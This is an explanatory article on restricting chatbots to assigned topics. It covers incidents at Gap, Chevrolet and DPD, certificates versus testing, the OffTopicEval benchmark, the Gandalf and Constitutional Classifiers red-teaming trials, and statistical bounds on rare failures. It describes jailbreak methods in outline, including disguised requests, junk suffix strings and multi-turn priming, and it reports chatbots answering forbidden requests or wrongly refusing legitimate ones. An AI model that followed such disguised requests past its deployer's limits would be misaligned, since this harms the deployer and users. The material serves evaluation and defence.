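# Proving versus Testing That a Language Model Stays on Topic

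## What does it mean to restrict a language model to certain topics?

A language model is a program that continues text. Organisations build chatbots on language models because one model can converse about almost anything, but most want a chatbot that keeps to one subject. A health service wants one that discusses health, a tax office one that discusses tax, and a shop one that discusses its stock. A topic restriction is whatever keeps the chatbot to its subject. The organisation that puts the chatbot in front of users, called the deployer in the research literature, can check in two ways whether the restriction holds. It can test the chatbot by sending it many requests and reading the replies, or it can look for a mathematical proof that also covers requests nobody has sent. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) presented what they describe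 as the first framework for such proofs.

Restrictions do fail in practice. In December 2025, a user got the chatbot on the clothing retailer Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The Information's *corporate chatbots gone wild* reports that Sierra, the startup whose software ran the chatbot, apologised to Gap. Sierra blamed a "bad actor" who had been trying to jailbreak the chatbots of more than a dozen of its clients. Jailbreaking means wording requests so that the model drops its restrictions. EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* relays Sierra's account that its abuse detection stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, where someone had "inadvertently misconfigured" the guardrails (mechanisms that hold a model to its deployer's rules).

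Other chatbots strayed off topic without any attack. A reporter for The Information asked the chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20 people, and it recommended two to three bottles. It also responded to requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. The chatbot of AutoRabit, a firm that helps developers manage application code, answered a question about psilocybin mushrooms by recommending a smaller dose for first-time users.

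Deployers object to this partly because they pay for the computing behind every answer. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes users who got past the shopping instructions of Rufus, Amazon's retail assistant, and could then use the underlying general-purpose model for free. In 2023, a chatbot run by a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, wrote Python code for a visitor. Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot* recounts that he had asked for the least car-related thing he could think of. Screenshots of such exchanges are weak evidence, though. Similar stories about McDonald's and Chipotle spread widely in 2026, and Fast Company reports that both appear to be fabrications.

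A chatbot's answers can also damage a company's reputation. In January 2024, the support chatbot of the parcel company DPD called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world" (Fortune, 2024), and the company soon switched it off. Within a week of the Gap story, a competing vendor, Rezolve Ai (2025), issued a press release about the embarrassment of global brands. Some answers are also dangerous. Emde and colleagues cite the Pak'nSave supermarket's meal planner, which in 2023 produced toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients.

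In the best-known legal case, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held in 2024 that the airline's chatbot was part of its website and awarded a customer CAD 650.88 for misleading advice on bereavement fares, as Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha explain in *No, you can’t blame your chatbot*. The advice was wrong but on topic, so a topic restriction would not have blocked it. The case is still relevant because it shows that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, and that responsibility covers more when the chatbot discusses everything. Emde and colleagues add that the law may require a deployer to verify its model, which is hard or impossible when the model will talk about anything. Some firms have abandoned open conversation because they worry about liability and loss of control, according to Olson (2025) in *AI’s Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*.

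### Tokens and probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, which are short units of text, often parts of words. The prompt, written x, is the sequence of tokens the model receives before it starts to answer, including the deployer's hidden instructions and the user's message. The response, written y, is the sequence it produces. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, "mat" would get a high probability after "The cat sat on the". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it picks a token that marks the end of the response.

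The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the prompt and of the tokens already written:

L(y | x) = l(y₁ | x) × l(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × l(y_N | y₁ … y_N₋₁, x)

Here l is the model's probability for a single next token, L is its probability for the full response, and N is the number of tokens in the response. Because L is a product of token probabilities, it shrinks fast as the response gets longer. If every token has probability 0.1, a response of 10 tokens has probability 10⁻¹⁰ and one of 100 tokens has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In base 10, the logarithms of those two probabilities are −10 and −100. Logarithms also make it easy to compare two models on the same response. If one model gives each token probability 0.1 and another gives each token 0.01,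 the probabilities differ by a factor of ten per token, so the difference between the models' logarithms grows by 1 with every token.

Any single long response is thus very improbable, even a good one. A health chatbot might often discuss sore throats and still give each exact wording a tiny probability. The chance that it gives tax-fraud advice in any wording is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that would count as such advice, and that sum can be large even if each probability is tiny.

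Software usually generates text by sampling, which means picking each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, because one different token early on changes the probabilities for everything after it. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a forbidden answer, a tester who sends it once will see nothing wrong 99 times out of 100.

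### Which responses are off-topic, and which are forbidden

Emde and colleagues define two subsets of all possible token sequences. The target domain, T, contains the responses the deployer wants the system to give. Everything outside T is off-topic, which research papers also call "out-of-domain" or "OOD". The forbidden set, F, is the part of the off-topic region that contains the responses the deployer wants to prevent. The other off-topic sequences are harmless, and many of them are gibberish.

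Their running example is a medical chatbot. To decide whether an off-topic response belongs in F, they suggest that the deployer ask whether anyone would want to extract it and whether it could hurt users, the deployer or third parties. Instructions for tax fraud go into F on both counts. "The sky is blue", repeated three times, is also off-topic, but it can stay out of F because nobody would bother to extract it and it hurts no one. A love poem is less clear because it is harmless to read, but people often ask language models for poems, and a health service that supplies them pays for the computing. Emde and colleagues conclude that a deployer might reasonably put love poems in F to protect its resources. They offer the two questions as guidance, not as universal rules.

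The deployer therefore decides where the line between the sets falls, and different deployers can classify the same text differently. Advice on a first dose of psilocybin is out of place on a software company's website, but a drug-counselling service might want its chatbot to give it. Working Python code is useless to a car dealer but essential to a programming assistant. Naming a subject is not enough to define the allowed set, because the subject can include text the deployer doesn't want. If the makers of a meal planner define T as "recipes", then T includes toxic recipes.

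T and F are sets of responses, not requests. The medical chatbot can be asked for help with tax fraud and decline without failing, but it fails if it gives that help, whatever the request looked like.

A restriction can also make the opposite error of rejecting legitimate on-topic requests or responses. The false refusal rate is the share of these that the system rejects (Emde and colleagues call it the false rejection rate). In one demonstration that Fast Company describes, Rufus made both errors when it refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing and then listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals.

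### Where a restriction can act

A deployer can intervene at several points between the user's message and the reply. An input filter checks the message before it reaches the model. The simplest filters look for keywords, and Reddit users who claimed to have got around the restrictions on Amazon's Rufus believed it relied on one of these. A more capable filter uses a guard classifier, a separate model that labels a prompt or response as allowed or not. For example, Llama Guard, released in 2023, sorts both prompts and responses into categories of unsafe content. Because an input filter checks only the request, a disguised off-topic request, one reworded to look on-topic, can get past it.

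The easiest way to restrict a model is through its system prompt, a set of instructions hidden from the user. The prompt might tell the model that it is a fast-food helper and should discuss only the menu. The model receives these instructions as text, along with the user's own words, and a user can write text that overrides them. Tufekci (2025), in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, writes that ordinary computer code gives a machine precise instructions, whereas a system prompt can only nudge a model. The nudge can still be strong. In 2025 a changed system prompt caused Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to bring up a nonexistent genocide in South Africa whatever users asked about. The company said that nobody had authorised the change.

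In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or on people's ratings of its answers, until it usually declines off-topic requests. This changes the model itself, so there is no instruction for a user to override. But Emde and colleagues point out that a large body of research shows attackers can recover what such training has suppressed.

A deployer can also restrict generation itself, so that the system can produce only certain things. Older website chatbots chose from a small stock of canned replies, which gives the deployer tight control but makes the chatbot much less useful. The replies also still need checking. For example, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket Woolworths, began telling shoppers about its "mother", apparently because of scripts that staff had written years before, according to The Conversation's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled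 about its ‘mother’*. A deployer could instead use a small model trained only on on-topic text, but Emde and colleagues found that such a model answers on-topic questions far worse than a large general one.

The output filter comes last and checks the finished response before the user sees it. It examines the text that would cause the harm, so disguising the request helps an attacker less. The filter can be a guard classifier or VALID, an algorithm by Emde and colleagues that releases the main model's response only if a small model trained on text about the allowed topics also assigns it a high enough probability.

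### What a test shows and what a certificate states

Deployers who have set up some of these defences usually test whether they work, either on a fixed list of requests or by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for prompts that make a system break its rules. The campaign against Sierra's clients was much like red-teaming, but uninvited. If the search finds nothing, the tester can report that the system gave no response in F on prompts x₁ to x_m. This result covers only those m prompts and the responses that happened to be sampled.

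Emde and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical health chatbot that declines to help with tax fraud, but offers a five-point plan when the same request ends with a short string of junk characters. The chatbot would pass a test that included only the plain request. Researchers have found real strings that work on many different prompts, and users can share them.

A certificate is a proved bound on a system's behaviour that holds for every input in a stated class. In the form a deployer would most like to have, it reads:

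for every prompt x, P(the response to x lies in F) ≤ ε

The probability here comes only from sampling. The bound doesn't depend on which prompts are common or who writes them, so it has to hold for the worst prompt an attacker could find, including one that uses a technique not yet invented. Testing shows only that the model stayed on topic for the prompts tried, but with this bound the deployer can say that for any prompt in the class, the model goes off topic with probability at most ε.

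How small ε has to be depends on traffic. Emde and colleagues consider a system that handles 10 requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and a deployer who tolerates one forbidden response a year. They recommend an ε of around 10⁻⁹. This calculation assumes that ε limits the probability of F as a whole, but the certificate they prove limits the probability of each forbidden response separately. F contains far too many sequences for anyone to add up these separate limits.

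A bound that is true but uninformative is called vacuous. For example, every model satisfies the inequality with ε = 1, since no probability exceeds 1. The class of prompts a bound covers matters as much as the value of ε. Certificates in some earlier work cover only prompts that differ by a few substitutions from a given one, whereas the class in Emde and colleagues contains every possible prompt. A proof also applies only to the system it describes, so it would not have helped Gap if the certified filter was what someone had misconfigured. And a chatbot that declines every request meets the bound with ε = 0, so a certificate means little to a deployer without a false refusal rate.

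## How is topic restriction tested, and what do the tests find?

A topic test, like a certificate, means little without a false refusal rate. Testers therefore send both on-topic and off-topic requests, and report the false refusal rate alongside the share of off-topic requests that the chatbot declined. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and six closed ones in this way. It turned each model into 21 different chatbots, with jobs such as helping a bank's customers, scheduling medical appointments and advising on human resources.

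### How a topic test works

The tester first writes a policy on what the chatbot should and shouldn't discuss. Lei and colleagues put each policy into a system prompt that describes the chatbot's role, which requests it may handle and which it must refuse. The prompt also contains rules for resisting manipulation, a standard reply to off-topic requests and a few examples.

Next, the tester collects on-topic requests. ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 questions for each of the 21 chatbots. Three people compared each question with the policy, and only questions that all three judged on-topic were kept. For the plainly off-topic requests, Lei and colleagues took 3,351 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, leaving out the parts that depend on opinion, such as moral disputes. Every chatbot received the same off-topic questions, so the bank's chatbot, for example, had to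 decline school mathematics.

The test also uses disguised off-topic requests. To make them, a language model rewrote each of the 3,351 MMLU questions separately for each of the 21 chatbots, so that it looked on-topic but still asked for the same thing. A second model compared the versions and found that about 98.6% had kept their content. This gives 70,371 disguised requests per language, or 211,113 across English, Chinese and Hindi. The test has only 3,150 on-topic requests, 50 per chatbot in each language, so each wrong refusal moves a chatbot's false refusal rate in that language by two percentage points.

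The choice of on-topic requests also affects the result. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) tested the same defences on 1,000 ordinary requests and on 60 legitimate requests written to look suspicious. For most defences, the share of blocked requests differed widely between the two sets. The paper also found that a strict system prompt made answers shorter even when the model didn't refuse, a loss of quality that a false refusal rate doesn't measure.

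After sending the requests, the tester has to decide which replies count as refusals. Reading 200,000 replies by hand is impractical, so testers search them for set phrases or have another language model judge them. Both methods misclassify some replies.

A refusal rate is based on whether requests are off-topic, not whether responses are, so it only approximates what the deployer wants to know. Almost any real answer to a biology question is off-topic for a bank's chatbot, so the refusal rate is a good guide to how often responses fall outside T. It is a poorer guide to F, because a correct answer about biology harms nobody and the bank might not mind it. Lei and colleagues still count such answers as failures, arguing that a deployer can't trust a model to follow complicated rules if it misses obvious off-topic requests.

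### Training on generated conversations

In 2024, two groups used language models to write training examples for topic restriction. One, at NVIDIA, fine-tuned the chatbot itself, and the other, in Singapore's government, trained a separate input filter.

For the NVIDIA project *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) found that the data developers use to teach models to follow instructions contains little that teaches a model to avoid a subject. To fill this gap, they chose nine fields, including health, banking and tax, and had GPT-4 Turbo write 60 scenarios for each. Two conversations per scenario gave 1,080 in total. For each conversation, they then generated five distractors, which are user messages that lead away from the topic. For example, a user booking a flight asks how to get a pilot's licence. In the training data, the chatbot replies to every distractor with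 the same apology, explaining that it can only answer questions related to the scenario.

Sreedhar and colleagues fine-tuned an NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size). They tested it on banking conversations, which they had kept out of the training data. Before fine-tuning, the model turned away 22.9% of the distractors that GPT-4 Turbo had written. Afterwards it turned away 99.2%, compared with 74.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

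When two human experts wrote the distractors, five for each of 20 banking conversations, the fine-tuned model's rate fell to 74.7% and GPT-4 Turbo's to 52.5%. Another version of the 43-billion-parameter model, trained on conversations generated by the open model Mixtral, turned away 94.9% of these distractors. It also wrongly refused 3.3% of on-topic messages, compared with 0.5% for the version trained on GPT-4 Turbo's data.

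People's distractors were harder because they stayed closer to the conversation. For example, after a chatbot has booked a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is easy to recognise as off-topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like a natural next step. About two thirds of the generated distractors broke the rule on which subjects the chatbot could discuss, compared with only a third of the experts' distractors. The others broke rules about tone, the order of the conversation or specific forbidden subjects. Nearly all the models also became easier to distract as conversations got longer.

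The test with human distractors is small and covers only banking. Its scoring may also favour the fine-tuned models, because Sreedhar and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario". Every model was instructed to use that apology, but only the fine-tuned ones had been trained to, so the search could miss replies from other models that steered the user back in different words. In one standard test, the fine-tuned model was also about as good as Llama Guard at recognising toxic messages, without being trained to do so.

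Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, wanted a filter that a deployer could build before launch, when there are no real user messages to learn from. Their filter is a small classifier that takes the system prompt and the user's message together and estimates the probability that the message is off-topic. GPT-4o generated more than two million pairs of system prompts and messages, about half of them on-topic. The researchers trained two versions of the filter on a subset of these pairs.

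On 17,201 generated pairs, the better version of the filter caught 99% of the off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. GPT-4o, given only instructions to stay on topic, caught 97%, and 94% of its refusals were correct. Since about half the pairs were on-topic, GPT-4o wrongly refused roughly 6% of on-topic messages, while the filter wrongly flagged roughly 1%.

If a chatbot's users mostly stay on topic, blocking even 1% of legitimate messages can make a large share of the filter's refusals wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 messages are off-topic. A filter that catches 99% of off-topic messages and blocks 1% of legitimate ones would correctly refuse 99 messages but also block 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so half of its refusals would be wrong.

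As in the NVIDIA project, the filter did less well on messages from other sources. Chua and colleagues took harmful requests from three existing collections and paired them with random system prompts, so that nearly all were off-topic. The version that had caught 99% of the generated off-topic messages caught 74% to 83% of these, depending on the collection. The other version, which had done slightly worse on the generated data, caught 86% to 99%. A deployer choosing between them on generated data alone would have picked the version that caught fewer of these requests.

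Both versions of the filter can check more than 1,900 messages a minute on a single modest graphics processor. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used the filter internally since September 2024, and has used the same method to build filters for other problems, such as replies that reveal the system prompt. However, the topic filter has been tested mostly in English and on single messages, and it does not take the chatbot's response as input.

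In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a similar approach at Anthropic on a larger scale. They generated training data from written rules and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check responses. Their filters block a dangerous topic rather than everything outside an allowed topic, but they have faced far more determined attackers.

### How 26 models performed

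Lei and colleagues combine their results into a single score:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is the percentage of on-topic requests that the model accepts. R is the average of its refusal rates for plainly off-topic requests and for disguised ones. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model that refuses everything has A = 0 and scores 0.

Qwen-3 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, accepted 99.05% of on-topic requests in English. It refused 99.32% of plainly off-topic requests and 28.70% of disguised ones. Its score is therefore:

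R = (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01

score = 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77

The model answered more than 71% of the disguised requests, even though its score looks respectable. The separate rates are more useful to a deployer than the score. The table gives the English rates for ten of the models.

| Model | On-topic accepted (%) | Plainly off-topic refused (%) | Disguised refused (%) | Score |
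|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 | 73.33 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.71 | 94.22 | 18.21 | 63.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
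| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

Most of the open models recognised plainly off-topic requests much more often than disguised ones. After naming Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, Lei and colleagues write that models miss 12.24% of plainly off-topic requests and 70.72% of disguised ones. The first figure matches the paper's table, but the second is too low. The three models refused 17.04% of disguised requests on average, so they missed about 83%. The 70.72 is the drop in their average refusal rate, in percentage points, from 87.76% for plainly off-topic requests to 17.04% for disguised ones.

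The best closed models did far better. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more than 95% of disguised requests while accepting nearly all the on-topic ones, though GPT-5 let through more than a third of the disguised requests. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe the newest systems. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand someone who keeps trying. Lei and colleagues got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a programming question outside their assigned jobs by rewording the request further.

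Claude 3.5 Haiku had the opposite weakness. It answered 92% of the plainly off-topic questions but refused 78% of the disguised ones. This counts against the argument that a model that misses obvious cases will also miss harder ones.

Larger models weren't reliably better. Among the Qwen-3 models, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 45.95% of disguised requests, while the 32-billion-parameter model refused 17.49%. Results were also mixed for reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, although Lei and colleagues conclude that it makes models easier to lead off topic. With reasoning, the 32-billion model's refusal rate on disguised requests fell to 3.92%, but the 30-billion model's rose from 23.95% to 93.10%. That gave the 30-billion model a score of 88.64, well above the 79.96 of Mistral 24B, which the paper names as the strongest open model.

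Models generally refused more disguised requests in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Qwen-3 235B, for example, refused 39.62% in Chinese and 61.57% in Hindi. The researchers translated these requests from the disguised English versions, which may have weakened the disguise. Some models also refused more requests of every kind, including on-topic ones. In Hindi, Mistral 24B refused 96.80% of disguised requests but accepted fewer than half of on-topic requests.

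A model can become more likely to answer off-topic requests once it has answered one. In a further experiment with the human-resources chatbot, Lei and colleagues first sent a disguised request that the model was likely to answer, then sent other off-topic requests in the same conversation. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 68.92% to 2.79% on disguised requests and from 99.60% to 52.99% on plainly off-topic ones. A test that starts a new conversation for every request can therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is.

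In the same experiment, results varied widely between chatbots built on one model. Llama-3.3 70B normally refused 68.92% of disguised requests as a human-resources chatbot, but its average across all 21 jobs was 4.21%. A deployer therefore has to test its own chatbot rather than rely on a published average.

Lei and colleagues also tried two simple fixes that each add an instruction after the user's message. Prompt grounding tells the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Query grounding tells it to reduce the request to its shortest form before responding. Prompt grounding raised Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate on disguised requests to 85.43% and barely changed its acceptance of on-topic ones. Its score rose by 41 points to 94.99, and Qwen-3 30B's rose by 27. Query grounding raised the same two models' scores by 23 and 18 points, and each method raised GPT-5's by about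 3.

Other models became less useful. With prompt grounding, Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37.14% of on-topic requests, about half as many as before, and its score fell by 13 points. On-topic acceptance fell from 96.67% to 56.57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller closed model, and from 75.43% to 30.48% for Mistral 24B in Chinese. The extra sentence takes almost no effort to add, but a deployer has to measure false refusals again after adding it.

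### What red-teamers found

Human attackers can adapt their requests to the chatbot's answers, unlike a fixed list of requests. Pfister and colleagues at the security company Lakera studied such attackers through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Each level adds or changes a defence. In October and November 2024, they ran a randomised version of the game and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. Some players faced a general assistant, some a chatbot restricted to particular topics, and some a tool that only summarised text. The game also assigned each player one of three OpenAI models at random.

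Players solved fewer levels against the topic-restricted chatbot than against the general assistant:

| Model | General assistant | Topic-restricted chatbot | Summarising tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.50 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4 | 1.73 | 1.37 | 1.28 |

The restriction reduced the average by 7% with GPT-3.5, 25% with GPT-4o mini and 21% with GPT-4. But on the hardest level, 6.4% of players beat the topic-restricted chatbot, compared with 2.9% for the general assistant. Only players who had solved the earlier levels reached that level, so the two groups may have differed in skill. The trial gives some evidence that a narrower chatbot is easier to defend, but it doesn't measure how often a topic restriction fails, because all the players were looking for a password rather than an off-topic answer.

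Attackers usually need several attempts, so a deployer can stop some attacks by ending a session after repeated flagged messages. Pfister and colleagues calculated that a limit of three flagged messages would stop about 75% of the attacks that had got past every individual defence. This limit would also end some legitimate users' sessions.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have faced longer attacks with larger rewards. Unlike a topic restriction, which allows only one subject, these filters block only information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the first trial, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. They were trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer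 all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. A topic restriction has to meet a stricter standard, because a single forbidden response is a failure. The filter failed that standard many times. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, and four contained an answer to the hardest. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggested, because the participants had mostly exploited the automatic grading.

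The red-teaming also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One report seemed to contain answers to every question, but a programming error had let users receive up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged a response. A proof about the intended design would have missed this error, as it would have missed the misconfiguration at Gap.

Sharma and colleagues later replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to compare the defences. The prompts succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its ordinary safety training, 2% with an input filter and 0.5% with filters on both input and output. But this first version was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot.

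Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing and focused on chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version reduced the success rate of 10,000 generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a difference that could be due to chance, and increased the computing required by 23.7%.

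In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by a filter for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case. Participants had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although it could have updated a real product once attacks began to succeed.

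Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the older design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and compared it with three new ones. The exchange classifier judges each response together with the request that led to it. The two-stage system screens every exchange with a small classifier and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal signals, and combines the probe's output with the larger classifier's. In the table, a serious find is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

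| System | Red-teaming attempts | Serious finds | Extra computing (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no universal jailbreak. The clearest improvement is in compute. If the older design added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system adds less than 1%. The refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' own measurements, a smaller drop than the one they cite, which starts from the 0.38% reported in 2025.

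The results also depended on who was searching. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system had the lowest rate of the four, with one serious find, but the counts are too small to rank the new designs with confidence. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between one and two serious finds on average, so testers might expect to find one even if the final system were no stronger.

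## How much can a clean test result prove?

If a tester sends a chatbot many off-topic requests and gets no forbidden responses, the chatbot may never fail, or it may fail too rarely for the test to detect. A short calculation shows how high the failure rate could still be.

### The bound from zero failures

Let p be the probability that a random off-topic request gets a forbidden response. One trial is clean with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit at 95% confidence, the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

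(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because the natural logarithm ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the failure rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure, so the tester rules those rates out. The 95% is the method's reliability over many tests, not the probability that this particular chatbot is safe.

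A chatbot that declined all 3,351 plainly off-topic questions in OffTopicEval could still have a failure rate as high as 3/3,351, or about 0.09%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would answer about nine of 10,000 similar requests a day. A single failure in the test would raise the upper limit to about 0.14%.

Emde and colleagues recommend a target of one in a billion, for which n is 3/10⁻⁹, or three billion clean trials. At 10 requests a second, the traffic in their example, the test would take nine and a half years. One failure would extend it to about 15 years.

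### Do test prompts resemble real ones?

The 3/n bound holds only if the test prompts resemble future prompts, the trials are independent and the judge labels every response correctly. Chatbot tests can violate all three conditions.

Results are not independent when a test contains many versions of the same request. For OffTopicEval's 70,371 disguised requests in English, the 3/n limit is about 0.004%, but the requests are 21 rewordings of each of 3,351 questions. If a model answers a disguised physics question as a bank's assistant, it may well answer the same question as a medical scheduler. In the extreme case where all 21 versions of each question get the same result, the test has only 3,351 independent trials and the limit rises to 0.09%.

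A developer can check after release whether test prompts resemble the ones users send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. Once the new model was public, the same grader measured the real rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

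The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so earlier users' prompts were a fairly good substitute for later ones.

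The method did less well when compared with simply assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation's forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but overall it was no better. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better forecast in eight of 11 cases.

Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, 30,000 times the target of one in a billion. At that rate, a system with 315 million requests a year could fail more than 9,000 times a year. Their data come from ordinary ChatGPT users and exclude business customers, so a deployer with a specialised chatbot would need data from its own conversations.

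### When the judge misses failures

Suppose a chatbot gives forbidden responses to 100 of every 10,000 off-topic requests, and the judge misses 5% of those responses. In a test of 10,000 requests, the judge flags 95 failures and passes five. If the judge missed failures at random, the misses would matter little, because the tester could correct the bound by dividing it by 0.95.

But suppose the judge always misses the same kind of response, such as forbidden advice written as a story. The developer fixes everything the judge flagged and repeats the test. The judge now finds no failures in 10,000 trials, so the 3/n bound gives a limit of 0.03%, but the true failure rate is 0.05%. Three billion clean trials would lower the limit to one in a billion, and the true rate would still be 0.05%.

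People can check the judge, but only on a small sample. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen replies that the judge passed and find no forbidden ones, the 3/n bound gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of passed replies that are forbidden. Having the judge read millions more replies doesn't lower that limit.

### Why attackers break the bound

The 3/n bound applies to prompts drawn at random from a fixed pool, but an attacker chooses prompts deliberately. The junk string that got past Emde and colleagues' hypothetical health chatbot would almost never turn up in random test prompts. The chatbot could therefore pass a test of any practical size, and an attacker who knew the string could still use it repeatedly.

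Published defences often fail once attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), more than 95% of adapted attacks got past two defences that had let through as few as 1% of attacks in a fixed test. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which attacks got past all eight defences tested.

Red-teaming finds more of these failures than random testing, but it doesn't restore the upper limit on the failure rate. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that a search that favours prompts that make the model fail can show where and how it fails, but not how likely failure is under a separately chosen distribution of prompts. So 200,000 red-teaming attempts without a failure don't justify a limit of 3/200,000, because the next attacker may search differently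 and ordinary users aren't trying to make the model fail.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A tester can learn more from each prompt by measuring the probability that it produces an unwanted behaviour, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls its elicitation probability. This probability can be above zero even if the model refuses the prompt on the first try.

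Such prompts are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most probable next token, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each. For Olmo-3 7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

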